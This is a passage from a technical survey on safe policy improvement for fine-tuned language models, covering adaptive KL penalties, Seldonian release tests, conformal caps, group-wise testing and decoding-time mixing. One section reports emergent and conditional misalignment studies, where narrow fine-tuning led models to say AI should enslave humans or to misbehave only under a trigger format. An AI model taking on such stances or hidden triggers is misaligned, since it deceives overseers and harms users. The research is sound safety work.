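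Llama-3-Instruct (8 billion parameters) fine-tuned with ε-DPO won 46.4% of comparisons on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length. The model won 40.3% with DPO and 43.4% with β-DPO, although Lee and colleagues took these two figures from earlier papers. On two other chatbot benchmarks, ε-DPO scored 36.7% to DPO's 32.6% on Arena-Hard and tied with it on MT-Bench.

Lee and colleagues point out that when the policy barely separates two responses, β-DPO lowers β, while their method, ε-DPO, tends to raise it. Both papers report gains over a fixed β, so better benchmark scores don't show that either rule identifies the prompts where the policy should stay close to the reference model. In DPO, β also scales the gradient, so some of the gain may come from changing how much the policy learns from each pair.

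Despite its name, token-level DPO doesn't vary β by token. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that DPO's policy drifts from the reference model faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. For each response, they add up KL(π_ref ‖ π) over the next-token distributions at every position. The first version of their loss is

−log σ( u − β·[ KL along the rejected response − KL along the preferred response ] ),

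where u is the usual DPO term, β times the difference in log-ratios. The loss goes up with drift along the rejected response and down with drift along the preferred one, so the annotators' choice determines where the policy may move. *TGDPO* (2025), which compared the methods on three chatbot benchmarks, found token-level DPO's performance "very close to that of DPO".

### A constraint that follows the policy

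Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, replace the fixed reference distribution with a corrected version of each response. The policy writes a response y. The reference model then reads the prompt and y, and either repeats y exactly or makes small corrections to produce y′. If y′ has a higher estimated reward than y, training adds the loss

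−η · log π(y′ | x),

which teaches the policy to write the corrected version. If the score doesn't improve, the constraint is switched off. The coefficient η plays the part of β.

In one example, the policy wrote a program that compiled but failed its tests because of an indexing error, and it scored −0.3. The refiner corrected the error, and the score rose to 1. The tokens before the correction added almost nothing to the loss because the policy already gave them high probability. As training went on, the refiner had less to correct, and the constraint relaxed without a schedule.

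Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on four sets of programming problems. The average score was 25.2% before training, 29.3% with DAPO alone and 33.0% with DAPO and the refiner. Adding the refiner raised the score by 13% relative to DAPO alone, but training took 48% longer.

This is a favourable case because, with unit tests, the filter usually keeps real corrections. A learned reward could make the constraint fail where it is most needed. If the policy finds a response that the reward model overrates, a sensible correction removes the overrated feature and so lowers the score. The filter then discards the correction, and nothing pulls the policy back. The dialogue experiment did use a learned reward model, but the reported reward came from that same model. The result shows that training stayed stable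 but doesn't show whether true reward improved.

SPIBB's constraint is activated by weak evidence, whereas the refiner's is activated when the estimated reward can be improved, so the refiner depends on that estimate twice. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation comes closer than the refiner to using evidence about the reward, because it steers the policy away from text unlike the reward model's training data.

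### Does varying the strength help at equal distance?

Varying the penalty by token or by prompt usually changes its total too, so a method can look good only because the old β was too strong or too weak. A fair test tunes the uniform β first, then compares true reward or safety at the same KL divergence from the reference model. None of the methods here that vary the penalty's strength has been shown to beat a well-tuned uniform β in such a test.

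Weights that average 1 can still change the total penalty because, as *MGE-PO* warns, they can be correlated with the KL values they multiply. Suppose a high-certainty token has a KL of 0.01 and a weight of 1.2, and a low-certainty token has a KL of 0.50 and a weight of 0.8. The weights average 1, but applying them lowers the total penalty from 0.51 to 0.41.

Vassoyan and colleagues compared the two penalties at a single coefficient, 5. Since J(s)^k is never above 1, the modified penalty is never stronger than the original, so a lower uniform β might have produced some of the same gain. Wu and colleagues tested several fixed values of β to motivate their method, but they reported the method's advantage as win rates without matching KL.

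Qi and colleagues come closer by testing three uniform strengths. Their position-based constraint is clearly better than a uniform constraint of strength 0.5, but they tested nothing between 0.5 and 2 and didn't compare models at equal KL. Still, the results on ordinary tasks make it unlikely that a stronger uniform constraint would have been both as safe and as useful as the position-based one.

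Lee and colleagues plotted win rate against KL for four values of β, using a 2-billion-parameter model. At the same KL, ε-DPO beat a version of DPO that keeps updating its reference model. Against DPO with a fixed reference, they claim only that ε-DPO's best win rate is higher, and the two methods may reach their best win rates at different KLs.

Zeng and colleagues report a better trade-off between reward and KL than DPO achieves, but their penalty coefficient β is the same for every token. Their result supports changing which divergence the loss measures, and on which responses, rather than varying the penalty's strength.

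The published curves don't allow the refiner comparison to be made at equal KL, because the refined policy's KL keeps rising while the KL-penalised policy's levels off. Ma and colleagues also raised the learning rate until training with the KL penalty began to collapse, then tuned the KL coefficient to stabilise it. They chose this setting because they expected a fixed reference to hold the policy back in it, so the results don't show how the methods compare when each has its own best learning rate.

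Comparing policies at the same total KL from the baseline would show whether it matters where a policy moves, but a state-wise constraint might justify a larger total. In the example with 10,000 observations for one prompt and 4 for the other, the policy with the best error-weighted guarantee moved furthest from the baseline, and it moved only on the prompt with 10,000. A test of safe policy improvement would therefore also have to report true reward separately for prompts with strong and weak evidence, which none of these experiments does.

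## Can the finished model be tested against the baseline before release?

State-wise constraints limit what a model learns. Developers can instead train the model however they like and release it only if a statistical test shows that it is good enough. They then don't need an error limit e(x, y) for every response, because the test directly estimates the finished model's average performance.

### Candidate, test or no solution

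Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, developed this approach for the offline problem. The user sets a minimum performance, usually the baseline's, and an accepted risk δ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find the policy with the best predicted performance among those likely to pass the test.
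3. Use the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on this candidate's performance.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least the minimum. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and keep the baseline.

The probability of returning a policy that falls short is at most δ, however the search found the candidate.

The guarantee depends on testing only one candidate. If the algorithm tested two bad policies and returned whichever passed, its error rate could reach 2δ. A developer who runs independent tests on 20 bad checkpoints at δ = 0.05 has up to a 64% chance of passing at least one. Repeating the whole procedure also adds risk. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the upper bound on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the risk over ten rounds could be as high as 50%.

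The test can require a lot of data. On Mountain Car, a simulated task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, the strictest version never changed the policy with 50 recorded runs but found improvements with 900. It found improvements with 400 when it searched only mixtures of the baseline and a new policy. A looser version, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data, found improvements with as few as 50 runs, but its guarantee is only approximate. All versions accepted bad policies in less than 0.6% of cases, well below the 5% the settings allowed.

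In these experiments, the minimum was itself an estimate of the baseline's performance. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in that estimate.

### Why long responses defeat importance weighting

The recorded runs show what happened under the baseline, not under the candidate. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each run more heavily if the candidate would have produced it more often. The weight is

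w = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / π0(a_t | s_t),

the product of the probability ratios at every step.

Suppose the baseline gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the candidate gives each 0.5. Each recorded A gets a weight of 0.625 and each recorded B a weight of 2.5. If A appears 80 times in the records with an average reward of 0.5, and B appears 20 times with an average reward of 0.9, the weighted average is 0.70. This is the average reward the candidate would get by giving each response half the time.

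The estimate is correct on average, but its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Suppose that at every token the baseline chooses between two words with equal probability, and the candidate chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared weight is 1.04 for one token and 1.04²⁰⁰, or about 2,550, for 200 tokens. A typical 200-token response has a weight near 0.02, and a few have enormous weights. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of samples by the average squared weight, which gives about 4 for 10,000 recorded responses.

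The strictest version of the test uses the lower confidence bound from Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). The bound caps very large weighted returns. Capping can only lower the estimate, so the bound remains valid, but it becomes very loose if much of the estimate comes from a few large weights.

Developers of a language model that answers single prompts can often avoid importance weighting. They can have the candidate model answer held-out prompts without showing users the answers, so they only need a way to score them. Importance weighting is still useful when the outcome depends on a reaction that developers can't reproduce, such as whether a customer bought something.

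### A safety test for fine-tuned models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in this way. Its method, HC-RLHF, is a Seldonian algorithm. Seldonian algorithms let the user define unacceptable behaviour and an accepted risk δ, and they can return "no solution found".

HC-RLHF trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. It then trains a candidate to maximise the reward, with a KL penalty, while satisfying

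mean cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.

Here τ is the highest acceptable average cost. K makes the constraint deliberately pessimistic, so that the candidate is likely to pass the later test. With B responses per training batch and n test prompts,

K = 4 · t_B / √B + 2 · t_n / √n,

where t_B and t_n are the 1 − δ quantiles of Student's t-distribution for samples of those sizes. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment.

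The candidate then answers the held-out prompts, and passes if

mean cost + t_n · (standard deviation of cost) / √n ≤ τ.

At δ = 0.1, with 128 responses per batch and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5, so the training target is an average cost half a standard deviation below the threshold. The test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations.

By the theorem, the probability that the algorithm returns a model with expected cost above τ is at most δ. Such a model can pass only if the upper confidence bound on its cost falls below its true expected cost, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the test costs are independent and that their average is normally distributed. Normality is a reasonable approximation for thousands of prompts. Hoeffding's inequality requires known limits on the costs instead of normality, but gives a wider margin.

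Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average harmfulness score without a confidence margin. They used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. For the Llama 3B models, GPT-4o mini compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, and more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29. The difference in harmlessness is only about two standard errors.

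In a check of the guarantee, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model in 30 runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model at δ = 0.1, which permits a 10% failure rate. If the runs were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, barely under the limit. However, the runs used resamples of the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate passed the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe models.

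### What counts as harm?

The theorem limits the average score from the cost model, which may differ from actual harm. For example, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that Safe RLHF's cost model rated as unsafe a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith.

Another problem with the threshold is that HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons. Comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant, and that constant can decide whether a model passes. Safe RLHF added loss terms that push harmful responses' scores up and harmless ones' down, which helps give zero a meaning. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so a threshold of zero doesn't correspond to any particular level of harm.

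Comparing the model with the baseline on the same prompts avoids this problem, because the constant cancels. Evaluators can then test whether the average difference is acceptably small, which is also closer to the aim of safe policy improvement.

Paired tests are simple when each answer either succeeds or fails. *TestPrism* (2026) compared a revised strategy for an AI agent with the original on 100 tasks. Both succeeded on 46 tasks and both failed on 40. The revised strategy succeeded on 12 tasks where the original failed, and failed on 2 where the original succeeded. If the strategies were equally good, each of these 14 differences would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability of at least 12 favouring the revised strategy would then be 0.0065, so the revised strategy passed.

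*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also allows for errors in the scores. It accepts an update only if

average gain − sampling margin − limit on evaluator error ≥ required gain.

Suppose the average gain is 0.06, the sampling margin is 0.03 and the evaluator's error could be as large as 0.05. The guaranteed gain is then −0.02, so the update fails even if the required gain is zero. More test prompts would reduce only the sampling margin. To reduce the bound on the evaluator's error, developers would need to check more of its scores against trusted judgements.

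HC-RLHF's guarantee also assumes that the mix of prompts after release will match the mix in the test. Chittepu and colleagues point out that harmful requests may become more common, and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. A new model's abilities may also attract new kinds of requests, which a test on old prompts can't cover.

### Capping the change instead of rejecting the model

A Seldonian test can reject a model but can't make it safer. Prinster and colleagues developed conformal policy control to adjust a finished model without retraining it. Their method limits how much more likely each response can become, using

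π_c(y | x) ∝ min( π(y | x), c · π0(y | x) ).

The cap c limits each response's probability to c times its baseline probability. The capped values are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the baseline gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the new model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With c = 2, the capped values are 0.1 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.2 and 0.8. Rescaling therefore makes B four times as likely as under the baseline, even though c is 2. A very small c gives exactly the baseline, and a very large one gives the new model.

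The method chooses c from examples of the baseline's behaviour, each labelled by whether it broke a rule. For each candidate value of c, it reweights the examples to match the capped policy and estimates how often that policy would break the rule. It also adds one imaginary violation with the largest possible weight, to allow for the unknown next response. The search starts with a small c and raises it until the estimated violation rate exceeds the user's limit α.

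For example, suppose 5 of 99 baseline responses broke the rule and α is 0.1. If every weight is 1, the estimate is (5 + 1)/100 = 0.06. If a larger c raises the weight of each violation to 1.5 while the other weights stay near 1, the estimate is 9/103, or 0.087, so the search continues. If the next value of c raises the violation weights to 2, the estimate is 12/106, or 0.113, which exceeds α, so the method uses the previous value of c.

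For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees that

average loss ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε.

The stability term ε measures the average relative change in the chosen c when one calibration example replaces another. If α is 0.1 and this change is 5%, the limit is 0.145. The guarantee also requires the baseline to have an average loss of at most α.

The theorem assumes exact weights, which require too much computation after several rounds of improvement. Prinster and colleagues approximate them in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply there.

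To use the capped policy, the system draws a response from the new model, accepts it with probability min(1, c·π0/π), and draws again after each rejection. In the example with c = 2, it accepts every A and 44% of Bs. This gives the right probabilities without computing the rescaling factor, but it can be impractical for long responses. In the earlier example with two words per token and c = 1, the system would accept about 15% of 200-token responses but only about six in a million 2,000-token ones. Prinster and colleagues also describe a sampler that compares each draw with the previous accepted one. It doesn't need a single worst-case limit on the probability ratios, but its samples follow the right distribution only after enough steps.

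The language model in their experiment had only 14 million parameters. It designed sequences of 32 tokens for an artificial problem that resembles protein design, in which some sequences are infeasible. After supervised training on examples from a genetic algorithm, the model improved over several rounds of DPO. Without the cap, more than 80% of its sequences soon became infeasible. The cap controlled this rate, and limits above α = 0.6 produced slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. This is good evidence that the cap can make exploration more efficient, but a limit that lets more than 60% of outputs break the rule is far too loose for most safety uses.

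A separate experiment on medical questions used a related method to limit the share of false claims in answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had already written. It removed low-confidence claims from those answers rather than controlling a policy.

### A good average can hide a bad group

HC-RLHF and conformal policy control both give guarantees about an average over prompts, so neither limits harm on a particular kind of prompt. Conformal policy control's guarantee also averages over possible calibration datasets, so the violation rate can exceed α for a particular dataset. HC-RLHF's guarantee is stricter in this respect because it limits the probability of returning a model whose average cost is too high.

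In the example of two prompts with 10,000 and 4 observations, the KL-trained policy gains 0.38 on the first and, if B is really worse there, loses 0.38 on the second. Suppose 90% of traffic is like the first prompt and 10% is like the second. The average gain is then about 0.30, so the policy would comfortably pass a test against the baseline, and a larger test would only make it more certain to pass.

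Capping doesn't distinguish between the two prompts either. Each model gives the same probabilities on both prompts, so any value of c produces the same policy on both. SPIBB's theorem also concerns average performance, but SPIBB copies the baseline on the prompt with 4 observations.

*TAME* (2026) found this in systems that repeatedly edit their own prompts and keep the edits that pass a test. In 12 of 30 runs without protection for individual categories, performance on some category collapsed, although the overall average rarely fell. No category collapsed in the 30 runs whose tests anchored performance to the starting version or to the best result so far. This protection reduced the average gain to about 0.30, from 0.40 under the simplest rule, which kept any edit that scored better.

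Limiting the total number of regressions gives only partial protection. *SAGE* (2026) requires a significant improvement and caps the share of tasks on which the new version does worse. But with a cap of 3%, a model could still fail every prompt from a group that makes up 2% of the test.

### What would testing by group cost?

Suppose each response either succeeds or fails, and the developers will tolerate a success rate up to 5 percentage points below the baseline's. They accept a 5% risk of approving a model that is worse than this. They also want a model as good as the baseline to have a 90% chance of passing. If the two models' outcomes differ on 10% of prompts, the usual approximation gives

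n = (z₁ + z₂)² · 0.1 / 0.05²,

where z₁ and z₂ are the normal quantiles for the required confidence and the chance of passing. For a single test, these are 1.64 and 1.28, so n is about 340. The table compares this with two ways of testing 20 groups.

| Test | Prompts per group | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average only | – | 340 |
| 20 groups, release the model only if all pass | 710 | 14,100 |
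| 20 groups, keep the baseline for each group that fails | 670 | 13,400 |

If the model must pass a test for every group before release, each test can keep its 5% risk of passing a model that is too weak, because a model that is too weak on one group can be released only if it wrongly passes that group's test. But a good model has to pass all 20 tests, so it needs about a 99.5% chance of passing each one to have about a 90% chance of release. If developers decide separately for each group whether to release the model, each test's risk has to fall to 0.25% to keep the total risk of a wrong release at 5%.

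Testing 20 groups therefore takes about 40 times as many prompts as testing the average. This is practical if a program checks the answers. Human judges would need to give 28,200 ratings for 14,100 prompts, even with one judge per response.

Finding enough prompts from rare groups is also difficult. If a group makes up 1% of traffic, developers have to sample about 70,000 random prompts to find 700 from that group. They can search for such prompts or write their own, but only if they already know the group matters.

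*BRIDGE* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer labels because it requests them only where the old and new models disagree. This works well for classifiers, which often give identical outputs. Two language models rarely write the same answer, so developers would first need a reliable way to identify the differences that matter.

Serious failures need a much smaller tolerance than 5 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs on less than 0.1% of a group's prompts, a model would have to answer about 3,000 of them without failing. Testing twenty groups this way would take about 60,000 prompts.

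*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) proposes testing the new model on each group and keeping the existing model when the evidence is too weak. Its evidence is mainly synthetic, and its small digit-recognition studies certified no new model. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't show developers could certify language-model upgrades on a realistic evaluation budget.

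## Does training on some prompts leave behaviour on others unchanged?

SPIBB's theorem covers policies stored as tables, which list the action probabilities for each state separately, so changing one row leaves the others unchanged. A language model computes its probabilities for every prompt from the same weights, so training it to improve its answers to one prompt can also change its answers to prompts where the developers wanted to keep the baseline.

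### Two prompts with overlapping features

Suppose a very small model describes each prompt by two features, and sets the log-odds of response B against A to

w₁ · (first feature) + w₂ · (second feature).

The prompt with 10,000 observations has features (1, 0) and the prompt with 4 has features (0.8, 0.6). At the baseline both weights are zero, so A and B are equally likely on both prompts.

Training on the first prompt alone, with a KL penalty at β = 0.5, raises the log-odds of B there to 2, a probability of 0.881. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the prompt's features, so only w₁ moves, from 0 to 2. This also raises the log-odds on the second prompt to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the probability of B there rises from 0.50 to 0.83, although training never used that prompt. If B is actually worse by 1 on the second prompt, the policy loses 0.33 there. The error-weighted guarantee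 for the two prompts together falls to 0.02, from 0.18 when the second prompt kept the baseline.

A larger change on the well-measured prompt makes this worse. SPIBB would always answer B on that prompt, and raising the probability of B there to only 0.99 raises it to 0.975 on the other prompt.

The weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −2.67 do what the developers want, giving B a probability of 0.881 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second. Training will only reach these weights if its objective includes the second prompt. They are also a larger change from the baseline, with a length of 3.33 instead of 2, and they change behaviour on other prompts. On a third prompt with features (0, 1), training on the first prompt alone would have left the probability of B at 0.5, but the corrected weights lower it to 0.065.

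A real network has billions of weights and can separate far more prompts than this, but ordinary training may not separate them. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this in *Selective Generalization* with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They taught the model to name a colour for a point on a plane, using a rule that depended on an accompanying word, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then reversed the colours for words describing positive emotions and trained on those words only. The model learned the reversal, but its accuracy on every other category of word, including foods and animals, fell to zero.

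Shared weights also let fine-tuning improve answers to new prompts, which a table with a separate entry for each prompt could not do. In another experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, training a model on greatest common divisors improved its answers to remainder problems, which did not appear in the training data.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of unwanted spread is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task produces harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code. The original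 GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

Training on secure code had no such effect, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the spread. The spread was stronger when a question resembled the training data, for instance when it asked for the answer as a Python string. We would expect this if the prompts had overlapping features. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning shifted the internal activations for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts in moderately to highly similar directions.

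It is unclear how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that a single rate doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Most of the experiments also use deliberately harmful data, so they show that the effects of training can spread very far, but not that they usually do.

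The amount that a trained behaviour spreads to other prompts is at least fairly regular. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one domain and measured unsafe answers in others. They converted each rate to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. When the converted rates outside the training domain were plotted against those inside it, the points fell close to a straight line, and roughly the same line fitted different models. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less reliable, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe answers.

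### Forgetting and KL distance

Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities it was not meant to change. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. When models performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less performance on the unrelated benchmarks than those trained on worked examples, even though the reinforcement learning used no KL penalty.

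They attribute this to reinforcement learning reweighting answers the model already gives. Suppose a question has two correct answers, which the baseline gives 30% and 10% of the time. Rewarding both equally produces a policy that gives them 75% and 25% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.92 from the baseline. Imitating an annotator who always wrote the rarer answer produces a policy that is also always right, but its KL divergence from the baseline is 2.30.

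In a small image-classification experiment, the KL divergence measured on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. For the language models, R² was 0.71. The best predictor was KL(π0 ‖ π), which averages over the baseline's answers. The reverse direction, which the usual penalty uses, had an R² of 0.93 in the small experiment. Measures of how far the weights had moved were much worse predictors, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

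*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52 (R² ≈ 0.27), and a larger KL didn't always mean more forgetting.

If the relationship holds, it is a problem for safe policy improvement, because a state-wise rule allows large changes on prompts with strong evidence, and a large KL on those prompts predicts damage on others. KL on the new task also doesn't show which other prompts will be affected.

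### Remedies during training

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on four harmful datasets (insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice). The aim was for the model to learn the narrow behaviour without it spreading to other prompts. The first three columns of the table average the results over the four datasets. The last column gives accuracy on a harmless task in which the meanings of plus and multiply are swapped.

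| Remedy | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain | Redefined arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on changes in internal features | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% |
| Steering with a "persona vector" | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 34.9% |
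| 5% ordinary data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 28.5% |
| 5% ordinary data, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 36.1% |

The KL penalty nearly stopped misalignment from spreading to general answers, but it also halved the narrow behaviour and made the redefined arithmetic impossible to learn. It applies to the same prompts that training is meant to change, so it restricts intended changes as well as side effects. Reducing its strength from 0.1 to 0.03 preserved the bad medical advice in full, but left 10% of general answers misaligned, compared with 20% without the penalty. On questions in Faroese, however, a language the model barely knew, the penalty raised accuracy from 41.6% to 44.6%.

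Persona-vector steering adds a direction associated with malicious answers to the model's activations during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction. It did well here but badly in reinforcement learning. On school mathematics, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. Adding steering at the strength used in the table lowered it to 38% instead.

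Mixing in selected ordinary data gave the best overall balance. The method scores candidate examples by how much less probable they are under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one, keeps the highest-scoring and drops refusals. Mixing in 5% more data adds about 5% to training compute. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 GPU-hours, while a hundred fine-tuning runs take about 80. The KL penalty needs few extra resources in their setup because they train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and can recover the original model's probabilities by switching it off. Each result in the table comes from one run per dataset, so small differences mean little.

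**KL on other prompts.** A penalty can instead apply only where behaviour should stay the same:

maximise E[ r̂(x, y) ] over prompts with strong evidence − β · E[ KL(π ‖ π0) ] over prompts with weak evidence.

In the two-prompt example, a large β in this objective leads to the corrected weights. Azarbal and colleagues tested the supervised version by training Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice while penalising KL on about 300 ordinary conversations. This gave one of the two best trade-offs between learning the medical behaviour and staying aligned elsewhere, ahead of more elaborate methods. Adding the same conversations to the training data instead slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model learned the medical behaviour less well.

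One likely reason is that the KL penalty is zero until the model changes, and compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Training on recorded answers instead makes one specific text more likely, which may not be what the model would have written. Kaczér and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they mixed in ordinary answers written by the original 32-billion-parameter model itself, 1.8% of general answers were incoherent, compared with 7.4% when the ordinary answers came from other sources. Misalignment was about the same. Neither group directly compared KL on the training prompts with KL on other prompts.

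The protection is mostly limited to the chosen prompts. In the colour experiment, adding one word from another category to the training data restored the right answers for that word but mostly not for the rest of its category. Adding five words restored more, including some answers in other categories. Words for negative emotions, which were closest in meaning to the words whose colours had changed, were the hardest to restore. Prompts that resemble the training task are therefore the most likely to be affected by it and the most important to include.

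**Mixing in ordinary data can hide misalignment.** In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary examples afterwards didn't fully remove the effect.

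These models had learned to behave differently on different prompts, which is what a state-wise constraint requires. But the boundary between the behaviours followed the format of the training data rather than the distinction a developer would have made. In another test, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip, and to none from someone bored on a road trip. A model can behave this way even if it gives few misaligned answers to general questions like those in the table above.

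**Limits on weight changes.** Keeping the weights close to their starting values is a poor substitute for keeping behaviour the same. In the two-prompt example, changing behaviour on both prompts took a smaller change in the weights than changing it on only one. Kaczér and colleagues cite a similar explanation for emergent misalignment, in which becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller weight change than becoming misaligned on one topic. If that is right, a limit on weight changes would favour general misalignment.

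Mukherjee and colleagues' results fit this. Low-rank adapters and weight decay, two common ways to restrict weight changes, reduced unsafe answers outside the training domain mostly by weakening what the model learned within it. Training only the last three layers worked better. For medical training and do-it-yourself test questions, the slope of the line was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. If 10% of outside answers are unsafe when the training-domain rate is 50%, raising the training-domain rate to 84% raises the outside rate to about 18% with the last three layers and 26% with the first three. For sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, the choice of layers barely mattered.

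Training less can still reduce misalignment while keeping most of the task performance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance, and that stopping early usually kept over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful about early stopping, because in their runs performance on the coding task kept improving after misalignment appeared.

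### Running the baseline alongside the new model

The other option is to let training change whatever it changes, and restore the baseline when the model answers. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, do this by running both models and mixing their scores for each next token:

next-token probabilities = softmax( λ · tuned scores + (1 − λ) · baseline scores ).

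Softmax converts scores into probabilities. At λ = 1 the system behaves like the fine-tuned model, and at λ = 0 it behaves exactly like the baseline. If the fine-tuned model is the exact optimum of its training objective, mixing the two models' probabilities over whole responses gives the same result as training with KL strength β/λ. Mixing token by token only approximates this, though in the reported experiments it behaved much like a retrained model.

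Liu and colleagues mainly use one λ at a time to find a good overall strength, but note that it could vary by user or task. It could also vary by prompt. In the two-prompt example, training leaves B at 0.881 on the first prompt and 0.83 on the second. Setting λ to 1 on the first and 0 on the second gives 0.881 and 0.50, however much the prompts' features overlap. SPIBB-DQN has the same advantage, because its network only predicts values and the policy takes the copied probabilities directly from the baseline. Conformal policy control also works at this stage, but it uses one cap for all prompts.

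Mixing doubles decoding time and memory. A system that only uses λ = 0 or 1 can avoid most of this because it runs only one model per reply. If the fine-tuning is in an adapter, the baseline is the same network with the adapter off, so keeping both takes little extra memory. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids the doubling by training a single model to imitate the mixture, but that model again uses the same weights for every prompt and no longer reproduces the baseline exactly.

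The harder part is choosing λ. A constraint in training needs an estimate of uncertainty for the training prompts, but a switch needs one for every request users send, including kinds the developers never saw. In the example, a switch that wrongly sends a tenth of the poorly measured prompts to the fine-tuned model reduces the average loss on those prompts from 0.33 to 0.03, but a switch that can't recognise them gives no protection.

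*When to Adapt* (2026) adds a switch to the network so that its adapter changes the output only where the input matches patterns stored during training. After training on news classification, the model scored 53.57% on medical questions, against 53.65% for the original model. This was an easy test, since an ordinary adapter trained on the same news data scored slightly higher than the original on those questions. The switch also depends on whether the text looks familiar, but a prompt can look very familiar when only four observations support its estimated reward.

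## What if the baseline cannot be trusted everywhere?

Safe policy improvement measures a new policy only against the baseline, so its guarantee is worth little on prompts that the baseline handles badly.

Copying the baseline can miss an improvement, as it may at the prompt with 4 observations. If the estimate there has the right sign and B is better than A by 1, the KL-trained policy at β = 0.5 gains 0.38, while SPIBB still gives the worse answer half the time. If the estimate has the right sign with probability p, the KL-trained policy gains 0.38 × (2p − 1) on average, which is positive whenever p is above one half. Four observations usually give a better than even chance of getting the sign right, so copying makes sense only if a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. It is hard to justify weighting losses more heavily if the baseline's usual answer is the problem.

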